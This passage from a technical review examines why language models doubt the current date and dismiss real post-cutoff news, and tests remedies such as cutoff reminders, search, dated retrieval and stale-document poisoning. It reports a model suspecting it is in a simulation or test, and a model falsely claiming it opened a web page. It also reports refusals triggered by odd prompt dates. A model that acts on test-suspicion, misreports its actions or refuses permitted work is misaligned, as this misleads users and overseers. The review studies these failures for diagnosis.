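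The training experiments count against a simple version of this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash acquired the doubt without reinforcement learning of its own. The team also swapped and removed answers for the 2,327 prompts where a model's answer mentioned that it might be in a simulation. This affected date doubt no more than the group's size would predict, even though the group was three times as large as the one for dates. If a general suspicion of being tested were the source, swapping those answers should have had a larger effect. Reinforcement learning on evaluations could still have produced the doubt in an earlier model, and later models could have learned it from that model's answers.

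The date problem may also cause the model to suspect a simulation or a test, the reverse of what Blair suggests. In Kaufman's traces, the model first meets facts from 2026 that clash with what it knows, and then proposes a simulation or a test as the reason. A developer can check this by giving the model the same task with a date from before its cutoff. If the model no longer raises these suspicions, the date was causing them.

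Another possibility is that date doubt is a side effect of defences against manipulation. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. These attacks often include false statements about the model's situation, and a claim that the year is later than the model expects looks similar. Karpathy's model accused him of trickery. This explanation predicts more doubt when the date comes from a user or a web page than when it is in the system prompt, which a model has more reason to trust. The five cases in the table above fit this prediction, but no published experiment has compared these sources of the date using the same prompts.

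Imitation has the best support, since changing only the teacher changed the doubt. However, it can't explain how the first model in the chain acquired the doubt. Suspicion of tests or defence against manipulation could explain that. A simpler possibility is that an early Gemini, with no date in its prompt, reasonably took 2025 to be the future, and later models learned to imitate the objection even when they had a date.

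### What might remove the doubt

When Karpathy turned on search, the model found current pages and conceded that he had been right. He described only its answers, though, so it may still have doubted the date without saying so. Kaufman's Gemini had search results and called them simulated, and a user of the code editor Cursor reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial share of their sessions, even after web searches. Blair found that searching to check for a simulation often left the model more convinced that it was in one. Search improves answers by supplying current facts, but there is only weak evidence that it changes how the model treats the date in its reasoning.

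*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that invented links. When the user made the same request in the ordinary Gemini app, it returned several good, current links. The app may have searched the web when the agent did not, which is a simpler explanation than the one the user suspected, that Google had trained the two differently.

A clock tool gives the model a date that doesn't depend on the user's word. The first thing to check is whether the model called the tool, which the application's log should record. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user gave Gemini 2.5 a link to a website that displays the current time. The model replied that it could open the page and that the page gave the date as May 2024. It was late March 2025, so the model had almost certainly not opened it. The model also called the date on a screenshot of the user's phone hypothetical.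 Even a real clock result may have limited effect. Su and colleagues found that nearly half of the answers that followed one still treated a past event as upcoming.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model that a gap between its training and the current date is normal, for example: "Your training ended some time ago. It is normal for today's date and the events in these documents to be later than anything you remember." This addresses the faulty step in Kaufman's traces, where the model treats unfamiliar events as signs of fiction. The remedy is untested. A fair test would compare it with irrelevant text of the same length and measure doubt in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer.

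Google's published advice addresses related but different problems. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces prompt lines that it attributes to Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Flash. The lines instruct the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and include "Remember it is 2026 this year." They could prevent searches for last year's news, but a developer who copies the sentence about 2026 must have software fill in the year, or it will become false in January 2027.

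According to Google Cloud's guide, Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when the prompt contradicts real-world facts. For hypothetical scenarios, the guide recommends declaring the supplied text the only source of truth, and its sample instruction tells the model to treat anything missing from the text as untrue. This is risky for real news because it asks the model to suspend judgement about whether the documents are genuine. The model would probably object to the date less often but accept forgeries more easily.

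Changing the fine-tuning answers is the only remedy supported by a controlled experiment. Only people who can train the model can use it, including anyone who fine-tunes open weights on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. They can run a date-doubt test on the teacher before collecting its answers and, if it fails, replace the answers that mention dates. The replacements should show the model using whatever date it receives. If they all asserted the same year, the model would learn to give that year even after it had passed.

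Developers could also write such examples from scratch. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tried this with other traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model first on documents describing the traits, then on synthetic conversations demonstrating them. The documents mainly taught the model to list the traits when asked, and early versions did not reliably act on them. What the model learned from the conversations carried over well to unfamiliar situations. A model that has only read about the time that has passed since its training might therefore explain it correctly and still dismiss a recent newsletter as fiction.

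In the same experiment, examples in which the model asked for clarification were each reasonable, but training on them together made it ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" Training on too many conversations about dates could similarly make a model comment on the date in every answer or accept any date, including 2031. The researchers reduced side effects by mixing the synthetic conversations with ordinary fine-tuning data and searching the examples for patterns that occurred too often.

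## Reminding the model of its knowledge cutoff

Few developers can change a model's fine-tuning data, but anyone who writes a prompt can add a cutoff reminder, which states the model's knowledge cutoff and sometimes explains how to treat later events. The date line lets a model infer that an event in November 2026 has already happened, and the cutoff reminder lets it infer that its training data could not have covered the event.

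### Kinds of reminder

The table compares the reminders in use with a date on its own, for an invented model with a January 2026 cutoff.

| What the prompt contains | Example | What the model can work out about a report from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | Today is 5 December 2026. | The event has had time to happen. Whether the training data cover it depends on the model's own guess about its cutoff. |
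| Cutoff only | Knowledge cutoff: January 2026. | The training data can't cover the event, but it may still seem to lie in the future. |
| Cutoff and date | Both lines | The event is in the past and too recent for the training data. |
| Cutoff, date and instructions | Both lines, then: "Search before answering questions about later events." | The same, and what to do next. |

Chat templates rarely include a knowledge cutoff without a date. The templates of Llama and the four other models that Zahran and colleagues tested all print a date right after the cutoff. With Granite and Mistral, a developer's own system prompt probably removes both the cutoff and the date.

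The date next to the cutoff can also be wrong. Llama 3.1's template prints 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. A user who keeps this default in December 2026 tells the model that its knowledge ends in December 2023 and that the present is July 2024. Any report from 2025 or 2026 will then seem to come from the future, even though the prompt gives both a cutoff and a current date.

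### When the cutoff and the date disagree

Zahran and colleagues also looked for the most disruptive dates to include in a prompt. Their program searched about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year, up to the year 9999, for the ones that most changed a model's output on practice questions. They then tested these dates on 96 new questions from each benchmark.

Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 18.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions when the date was 25 February 1941, and 20.8 points lower on following instructions when it was 28 September 1963. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 28.1 points lower on school mathematics when the date was 1 May 1342, and 36.5 points lower on multiple-choice questions when it was 17 January 3846.

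Most of the new errors were refusals. The researchers examined all 41 answers that Llama 3.2 got right with the normal date and wrong with one of two dates in 1963, on the multiple-choice and instruction benchmarks. The model refused 25 times (61%), usually with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that". Six of these refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Ten of the 41 were ordinary wrong answers. In the other six, the model did the task but questioned the date first, which broke one of the task's rules. For example, one task forbade commas, but the model used several when it said that 1 July 1963 was not a valid date.

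The model still had the knowledge. With the 1941 date, its loss on multiple-choice questions was 18.8 points when it wrote an answer and 5.2 when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

To test whether the cutoff line contributed, they kept the harmful dates and changed only that line. The table shows how many points Llama 3.2 lost in each case.

| Cutoff line | Multiple choice, 25 February 1941 | Following instructions, 28 September 1963 |
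|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

When the stated cutoff is 1900, the supplied date comes after it, as in normal use, and most of the loss disappears. This suggests that the model was reacting to a current date earlier than the end of its training. But a stated cutoff of 3000 still puts the supplied date before the cutoff, and it removes 40% to 61% of the loss, so the order of the two dates can't be the whole cause.

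The exact date mattered too. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.2 lost 19.8 points with 1 July 1963 but only 5.2 with 14 July of the same year. The samples are small, with each question worth about one point, and the researchers changed the cutoff line for only one model.

The other four models did not lose accuracy through refusals, although their templates print a cutoff and the search gave all four dates before it. SmolLM3's template even puts the cutoff directly above the date, as Llama's does. The largest loss among these models, 15.6 points for gpt-oss on following instructions, came mostly from answers that repeated themselves without finishing. However, Mistral's refusal rate on 100 harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones rose from 12% to 24% with some far-off dates.

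Dates that a working system would supply lowered scores much less. None of the dates from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers scored caused a statistically significant loss in any model. The largest losses were 6.2 points for Llama 3.2, 5.2 for Llama 3.1 and 12.5 for gpt-oss, again because of unfinished answers. With 96 questions per benchmark, the test could have missed small losses. A clock reset to 1 January 1970 also sends a date before every model's cutoff, but that date had no more effect than a random one.

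None of these benchmarks includes questions about news, so the results don't show how a cutoff line affects a model's acceptance of recent reports. But they do show that the combination of cutoff and date can make a model refuse to answer, which an accuracy score alone would record as missing knowledge. A developer who adds a reminder should therefore check that the inserted date is later than the stated cutoff, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

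### Instructions for later events

Telling a model its knowledge cutoff and the current date does not specify what it should say about an event it cannot know about. The model could deny the event, confirm it, suspend judgement or search for it, and Anthropic's prompts have addressed all four responses.

The early changes concerned Claude's denial of recent events. *what we can learn from anthropics system prompt updates*, a post by PromptLayer, which sells prompt-management software, compares successive versions of the system prompt. The October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Claude never to claim or imply that events were unverified rumours. The November version specifically forbade calling them unverified, rumours, alleged or inaccurate. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, replaced an instruction to tell the user about the cutoff with one to search automatically when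 asked about current news.

Searching is still the preferred option in the 2026 prompts, which also give more guidance for when Claude can't search. In that case, the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff. The Claude Opus 5 prompt adds specific instructions for one event, the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to the passage Willison quotes, Claude should confirm the suspension plainly, check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise direct the user to Anthropic's site.

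| Prompt | Instruction about events after the cutoff | Effect on a true report | Effect on a fabricated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Never call them unverified, rumours, alleged or inaccurate | Claude doesn't dismiss it | Claude can't call it false |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Search automatically when asked about current news | Claude can find support | Claude can notice that support is missing |
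| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026, without search | Neither confirm nor deny | The user gets no verdict | The user gets no verdict |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Confirm one named event | Claude confirms it | None, except for false details about that event |

The last two columns show what each instruction should do if Claude follows it, and a developer would have to test whether it does. Only searching gives the model new evidence, so only searching can be expected to make it better in general at telling genuine reports from fabricated ones. The ban on certain words applies equally to both kinds of report, and a model that obeys it may still doubt a true report without saying so. The passage for Claude Opus 5 is reliable but covers only one event. It also tells Claude that it knows about the event only from the notice, which explains why it has no memory of it.

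The 2025 and 2026 instructions apply to different situations, so they don't show that Anthropic has become more cautious about news. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the main prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The rule to neither confirm nor deny is therefore written for a Claude that can't look up recent news.

A conversation can also contain two correct cutoffs if the user switches models. Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.7 contain the same warning about this. An application that lets users change models needs a similar line, or the new model may treat the previous model's cutoff as a mistake.

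Developers who use Anthropic's API have to write their own reminder. One that draws on the wordings above could read:

"Your training data ends in January 2026, and today is 5 December 2026. You won't remember events between those dates, so failing to remember one is no evidence that a report of it is false. Judge the report by its source, its dates and whether other documents agree with it. Search if you can. If you can't, say which claims you couldn't check."

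The second sentence makes the correction that Bayes' rule requires. The third is included because the second alone makes a forgery as believable as a true report. This wording is untested, and a developer can find out which sentences help by removing them one at a time and repeating the test of genuine and fabricated reports.

### Choosing the cutoff to state

When asked for their knowledge cutoff, models usually give a date that is too early. For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz compared the cutoffs that models gave with those their developers declared. Of the 23 models with a declared cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date, six gave the same date and none gave a later one.

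Four of the six models that gave the same cutoff as their developers were Llama models. Llama 3.1's template prints the cutoff in the prompt, so the two Llama 3.1 models may just have repeated it. Of the 17 that gave a different cutoff, the two gpt-oss models gave September 2021. That was the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so the gpt-oss models may have learned the date from text written by or about ChatGPT. This would fit the Stanford finding that fine-tuning examples largely determine the year a model states.

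The Lodz researchers also measured each model's knowledge directly. They grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 into stories, used a language model to draft roughly 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713 after checking them by hand. One asks when the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of a scheduled holiday.

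Each model could answer "I don't know". Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed well with two human raters' scores on 500 questions (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83). An algorithm then sorted the answers by event date and detected points where the average score changed abruptly. xAI's Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, after which its score fell and its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%.

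| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | When its score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2023 (October 2023 in the study's table) | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
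| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

A developer who relied on Grok 4's own answer would have given the model a cutoff date about a year too early. The developers' dates were closer to the last drop in the score for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but were three to seven months after it for the other three models.

The researchers suggest that two falls in one model may reflect separate stages of training. That may be right for some models, but the fall in February 2023 appears in at least a dozen models from nine developers. So many companies seem unlikely to have changed their data in the same month, and the questions may instead get harder at that point. The last fall is therefore the better guide to a model's cutoff, and a developer should not tell Claude Sonnet 4 that its knowledge ends in February 2023.

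Refusals also complicate the measurement. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. Models sometimes learn in fine-tuning to decline questions about events after their stated cutoff, even if pretraining covered some of them, so refusals can rise before a model's knowledge ends.

### What happens when the stated cutoff is wrong

A small error in the stated cutoff does no harm for most news. A report from November 2026 is later than the training data whether the prompt gives the cutoff as January 2026 or January 2025. The error matters for events between the stated and effective cutoffs, and its effect depends on which cutoff comes first.

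The stated cutoff can be too late, as it seems to be for gpt-oss, whose template gives June 2024 although its reliable knowledge ends around September 2023. Suppose a user shows a model with these dates a true report of a big event from March 2024. The model can't recall the event, but the stated cutoff implies that it should. With the invented figures from the earlier Bayesian example, it gives the report a probability of 0.15 when the right value is 0.9.

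Now suppose that the stated cutoff is too early, and a user shows the model a fabricated report of a big event from a period that its training data cover. The model has no memory of the event, which is good evidence against the report and should lower the probability that it is true to 0.15. But the model treats the event as later than its cutoff, so it ignores this evidence and keeps the probability at 0.9. It may also deny knowledge of real events that it can recall.

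GPT-5.4 is an example of the second error. The hidden prompt that dmarkin complained about gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, which is 14 months too early. OpenAI adds this prompt even to API requests, so developers can't remove it. Another contributor to the thread got news as late as June 2025 from the model without a web search, so the model could still use later knowledge despite the wrong date. A third reproduced the fault and promised to raise it with the team. The gpt-oss template also gives June 2024, and OpenAI may have copied the date from an older prompt.

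Developers can add a line with the correct cutoff, but the model then receives two cutoffs, one from the added line and one from the hidden line, and may use either. They can check which one it uses by asking about several well-known events from early 2025, with and without the added line. If the model still declines to confirm the events when the line is added, it is probably using the hidden line's cutoff.

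For a model whose prompt they control, developers can measure the effective cutoff with a small version of the *LLMLagBench* test:

1. Write ten questions a month about unpredictable events, from a year before the developer's cutoff to a few months after it. Leave out contests with two possible winners, because the model will guess half of them correctly.
2. Remove the cutoff line from the prompt, since the model might otherwise decline every question about later events.
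3. Let the model answer "I don't know", and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
4. Group the results by quarter. With 30 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 8 points, so a fall to 20% is easy to see.

If the measured date and the developer's date differ, the earlier one is usually safer for a model that has to accept genuine news, because a cutoff that is too late makes it reject true reports from the months between. With the earlier date, however, the model will be more easily fooled about those months and may add needless warnings. If an application has to catch fabrications about that period, its developer should test both dates.

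Some researchers state an earlier cutoff on purpose, to make a model forecast past events as if it did not know the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 forecasting questions, 201 of them settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If they had complied, they would have forecast both groups about equally well, as human forecasters did, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in forecasting error between the two groups. More than 98% of the models' reasoning contained no reference to later facts, so reading it rarely revealed the problem. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify. An early cutoff in the prompt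 therefore removes later knowledge from a model's written reasoning more than from its forecasts, and testing a model on outcomes it doesn't know requires events from after its real cutoff.

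## Attaching dates to retrieved sources

A current date and a cutoff reminder can stop a model from ruling out recent events, but the model still needs a document to learn what happened. Retrieval software can show it that document with a date attached. The date can only matter if the system runs a search.

### Whether a search happens

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, told *Wired* that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

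*Wired* blamed the models' cutoffs. The cutoff for the version of ChatGPT it used was September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had searched only the second time. This compares just one answer from each day, and by 5 January there was more coverage to find. Still, the explanation fits how these products work. Searching takes time and computing power, so providers use unpublished automatic rules to decide which questions need it.

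Perplexity gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it. If so, a question about a real but astonishing event may be less likely to get a proper search because it sounds invented.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often commercial models search when they need to. They used 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs. Each model could call its provider's search tool. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it got 38 of 39 right when it did. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions where it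 didn't search.

The prompt may explain part of this difference. Mistral Small's prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, which a coding error left out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. However, Grok 4 Fast received the instruction and searched anyway.

The wording of the question seems to matter too. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model roughly by the share of questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it didn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue but only 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. The two groups contain different questions, so the cue may not be the only cause. Still, the gap gives developers another reason to try putting "As of December 2026," before a question.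 That prefix also helped models choose the newer of two facts in their weights. For an application that mainly answers questions about news, searching every time is safer than letting the model decide.

### Whether the model reads what it finds

A model can also search and then ignore most of the results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a case in which the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

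Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, in areas including sport, finance and medicine. Every prompt stated the date. For nearly all the facts, they gave seven model configurations the same ten search results and recorded which pages each one opened. The share of searches in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for the larger gpt-oss model to 76% for Qwen3-8B. Answers based only on snippets, the short extracts in a list of results, were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

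Weaker models open fewer pages, so this gap may partly reflect which models were answering. A second test gives better evidence that reading the page helps. On 50 claims about footballers' clubs and similar facts, Gemma 4 endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the same Wikipedia page was already in the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss model's endorsements fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

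Developers can put the text of the most relevant pages into the request, with their dates, instead of relying on the model to open them. Repeating the question after each page may also help, because the original can be far back in the request by then. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt, including the date, after each page, the models corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.

### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

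Reading a page can also make a model's answer worse, because outdated pages stay on the web. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) presents 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had made judges defer to federal agencies for four decades. Each case has a question, the current answer, the outdated answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

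Poisoning here means that a model answers a question correctly on its own but wrongly after reading the outdated document. The poisoning rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, so questions the model couldn't answer on its own don't affect it.

Six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions when the prompt included the current document. They corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. This is encouraging for getting models to accept new facts, but the prompt told the models to follow the document, and a one-line recommendation is less likely to raise suspicion than an astonishing news story.

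The same tendency to follow documents caused the poisoning. The table shows how often one outdated medical document overturned a correct answer in two small models, depending on how the prompt presented the document.

| How the prompt presented the outdated document | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Retrieved documentation" with its year | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" documentation with its year | 61% | 34% |
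| "Retrieved documentation", plus an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current", plus the same instruction | 76% | 66% |

The instruction roughly doubled the damage. When the researchers added it to the plain version, 19 of each model's correct answers became wrong and none of its wrong answers became right. The models were partly following the instruction, so the first row is a better measure of their own judgement. But developers write such instructions to make models accept recent news, and the instructions also make models accept old advice more readily. The false label "most current" clearly misled only Qwen, and only without the instruction.

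With the instruction, poisoning rates in four open models ranged from 17% for Llama-70B on software to 91% for the same model on medicine. Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5, probably tested with the same instruction, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly on its own. After reading one outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It also lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

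Recognising that a document was outdated did not prevent errors either. In separate prompts that gave the document's date and the current date, Ahmed and colleagues asked the models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Of the 53 questions it had answered correctly in every version of the earlier test, it answered 35 wrongly or unclearly when given the outdated document and told to follow it.

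In these tests, the document was older than the fact in the model's weights. With news from after the cutoff, the document is newer than anything in the weights. A model that always trusts documents over its memory, or always does the reverse, will be wrong in one of these situations, but dates ought to let it tell them apart.

### The date on a document and the end of its validity

To test whether they do, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old advice stopped applying. They showed each model the old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a current date after it, and kept everything else identical. A model that uses the dates correctly should give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

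The score is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers also tested prompts that included the date the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
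|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-70B in 7. When the prompt stated the end of validity, whether in a sentence or a table, Qwen-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

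Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but don't reliably draw the right inference from them. That is only partly right, because the two dates are often not enough to determine the answer. Advice in a 2015 guideline may or may not have changed by 2026. To switch answers, the model has to recall the reversal and roughly when it happened.

The large models probably remembered many of the reversals. On their own, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B answered 70% and 74% of the recent medical questions correctly, but changing the date alone switched their answers in only 12% to 14% of cases. So they also failed to use knowledge they had. If a reversal came after a model's training cutoff, however, the model could not work out the answer from the old document's date and today's date, no matter how well it reasoned. It would need either a newer document or an explicit statement that the old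 one has expired.

When a document has an explicit expiry date, a model can judge whether it is still valid by comparing that date with the current one, and a further experiment suggests that the large models do so. For each model, Ahmed and colleagues took up to 20 reversals on which it already switched correctly. They copied the activations at the current date from the prompt in which the document was still valid into the prompt in which it had expired. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen-72B and 7.8 in Llama-70B. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds of one answer against another by about 2,500. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, shifted the preference by at most 0.04.

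Copying the activations at the first layer is almost the same as editing the date in the text, so the size of this shift is unsurprising. The layers by which the effect reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, are more informative. Three quarters of the effect had arrived there by layer 39 in Llama-70B, and 80% by layer 63 in Qwen-72B. Some of the attention heads that carried it also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number passed a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare quantities, and to need both quantities in the prompt.

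### Ranking newer documents higher

Software can also use dates before the model sees any documents. Search systems usually rank documents by how similar they are to the question, and a re-ranker then reorders the top results by other criteria. The one that Ahmed and colleagues tested gives each document this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing earlier advice

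Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose a collection covers 1996 to 2026. An outdated document from 2014 has a similarity of 0.80, and its 2023 replacement has 0.74, so ranking by similarity alone puts the outdated document first. Their recency values are 0.6 and 0.9. Without the bonus, the old document scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the new one scores 0.37 + 0.45 = 0.82, so the new one ranks first.

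If someone swaps the two dates by mistake, the old document scores 0.85 and the new one 0.67. Documents on the same subject usually have close similarity scores, so the dates largely determine their order, even when the dates are wrong.

In the experiment, the collection contained one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows poisoning rates before re-ranking, when the system ranked by similarity alone, and after it.

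| Subject and model | Correct dates: before → after | No dates: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen 2.5, 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5, 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, re-ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the changes were small and none was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

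The test also favours recency, because the newest document on each question was always the right one. On the open web, a new page can repeat an outdated claim, and a page from 2014 can still be correct about something that hasn't changed. Sorting by date therefore works better for subjects in which each version replaces the last, such as drug guidance or software manuals, than for news in general.

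### Old and new documents together

A search on a recently changed subject often returns both old and new pages. *ViAdminShift*, the benchmark on Vietnam's administrative reform, includes a test of this. It gave 12 models passages from before and after the reform, some from Wikipedia and some generated from the official tables, and asked about the current arrangement.

Seven small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) had not learned about the reform in training. When given only the new passage, they gave outdated answers to 2% to 19% of the questions. Adding the old passage raised the rate to 14% to 30%, and labelling each passage with its date lowered it by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers to 0% to 5% of the questions.

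Knowing about the reform may have protected those five, but they also differ from the small models in size or provider, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. For post-cutoff facts, every model is in the same position as the seven, because none learned about the change in training. No one has shown whether a large model in that position would handle mixed passages as well as the five did.

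The form of the passages mattered more than their dates. When the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one came from a template, the small models gave outdated answers 32% to 62% of the time, compared with 1% to 34% when they were given only the new excerpt. The models probably favored the old passages because template text is cleaner and easier to use than real text. If so, a developer may gain more by extracting the relevant sentence from the newer page than by adding dates to both passages.

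### Agents that drift back to a retrieved date

A search agent, a model that runs several searches and opens pages before answering, sees many dates and can lose track of the current one. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions on topics such as weather, share prices and exhibitions. A program gets the correct answer to each question from the relevant website at the time of the test. The system prompt gave the agents the current time to the second and instructed them to turn words like "yesterday" into calendar dates before searching. Over six days in January 2026, the best of eight models averaged 46.5%.

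One question, posed on 14 January 2026, was which exhibitions were starting "this month" at the museum in a city where an institute had opened on 28 October 2025. The agent correctly identified the city as Shenzhen, but then looked for exhibitions that started in October 2025. It had taken "this month" to mean the month of the opening it had just looked up.

Zhou and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 failed runs and attributed 20% of the failures to mistakes about time, including this one. Another 20% came from relying on snippets without opening the page, the same problem that Walters and colleagues found.

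More explicit instructions improved the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-235B. It scored 16.0% with a general research prompt, 24.6% with one that emphasised current information, and 28.2% when the prompt also required the agent to establish the current time and convert relative dates. Adding a warning not to confuse retrieved dates with the current one raised accuracy to 30.6%. That last gain is only about eight questions, and the model's accuracy varied between 24.5% and 35.6% from day to day in the main test, so the warning may have had no effect.

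A separate test of such a warning is also inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues expected the warning to help most with questions like the museum one, which need one step to identify the subject. They report that accuracy on these one-step questions overtook accuracy on the more complex ones, at 40.4% against 37.3%. But accuracy on the one-step questions was already 40.2% five days earlier, without the warning. The order changed mainly because accuracy on the complex questions fell from 44.1%.

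A simpler fix is for the application to replace "this month" with "January 2026" before the agent starts. The question then includes the date, and nothing the agent finds later can change it. The reasoning is the same as for putting "As of" in the question, but RT-QA did not test this replacement.

### The time of retrieval

Retrieval software often records a page's retrieval date as well as its publication date. Models can confuse the two, but the retrieval date shows how fresh the copy is, not how recent its information is, since software can fetch a page from 2014 today.

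*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date, and asked a question about a particular day. In one example, the older version has the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one has him at the Boston Bruins. The question is which team he plays for on 16 July 2025. Both revisions were made before that day, so the answer is Boston no matter when the software fetched each copy.

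The researchers then labelled one version as fetched on the day in the question and the other as fetched a day later. Moving the matching date from the newer version to the older one lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points in five open models, over 595 pages. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the prompt included an instruction not to choose by retrieval time.

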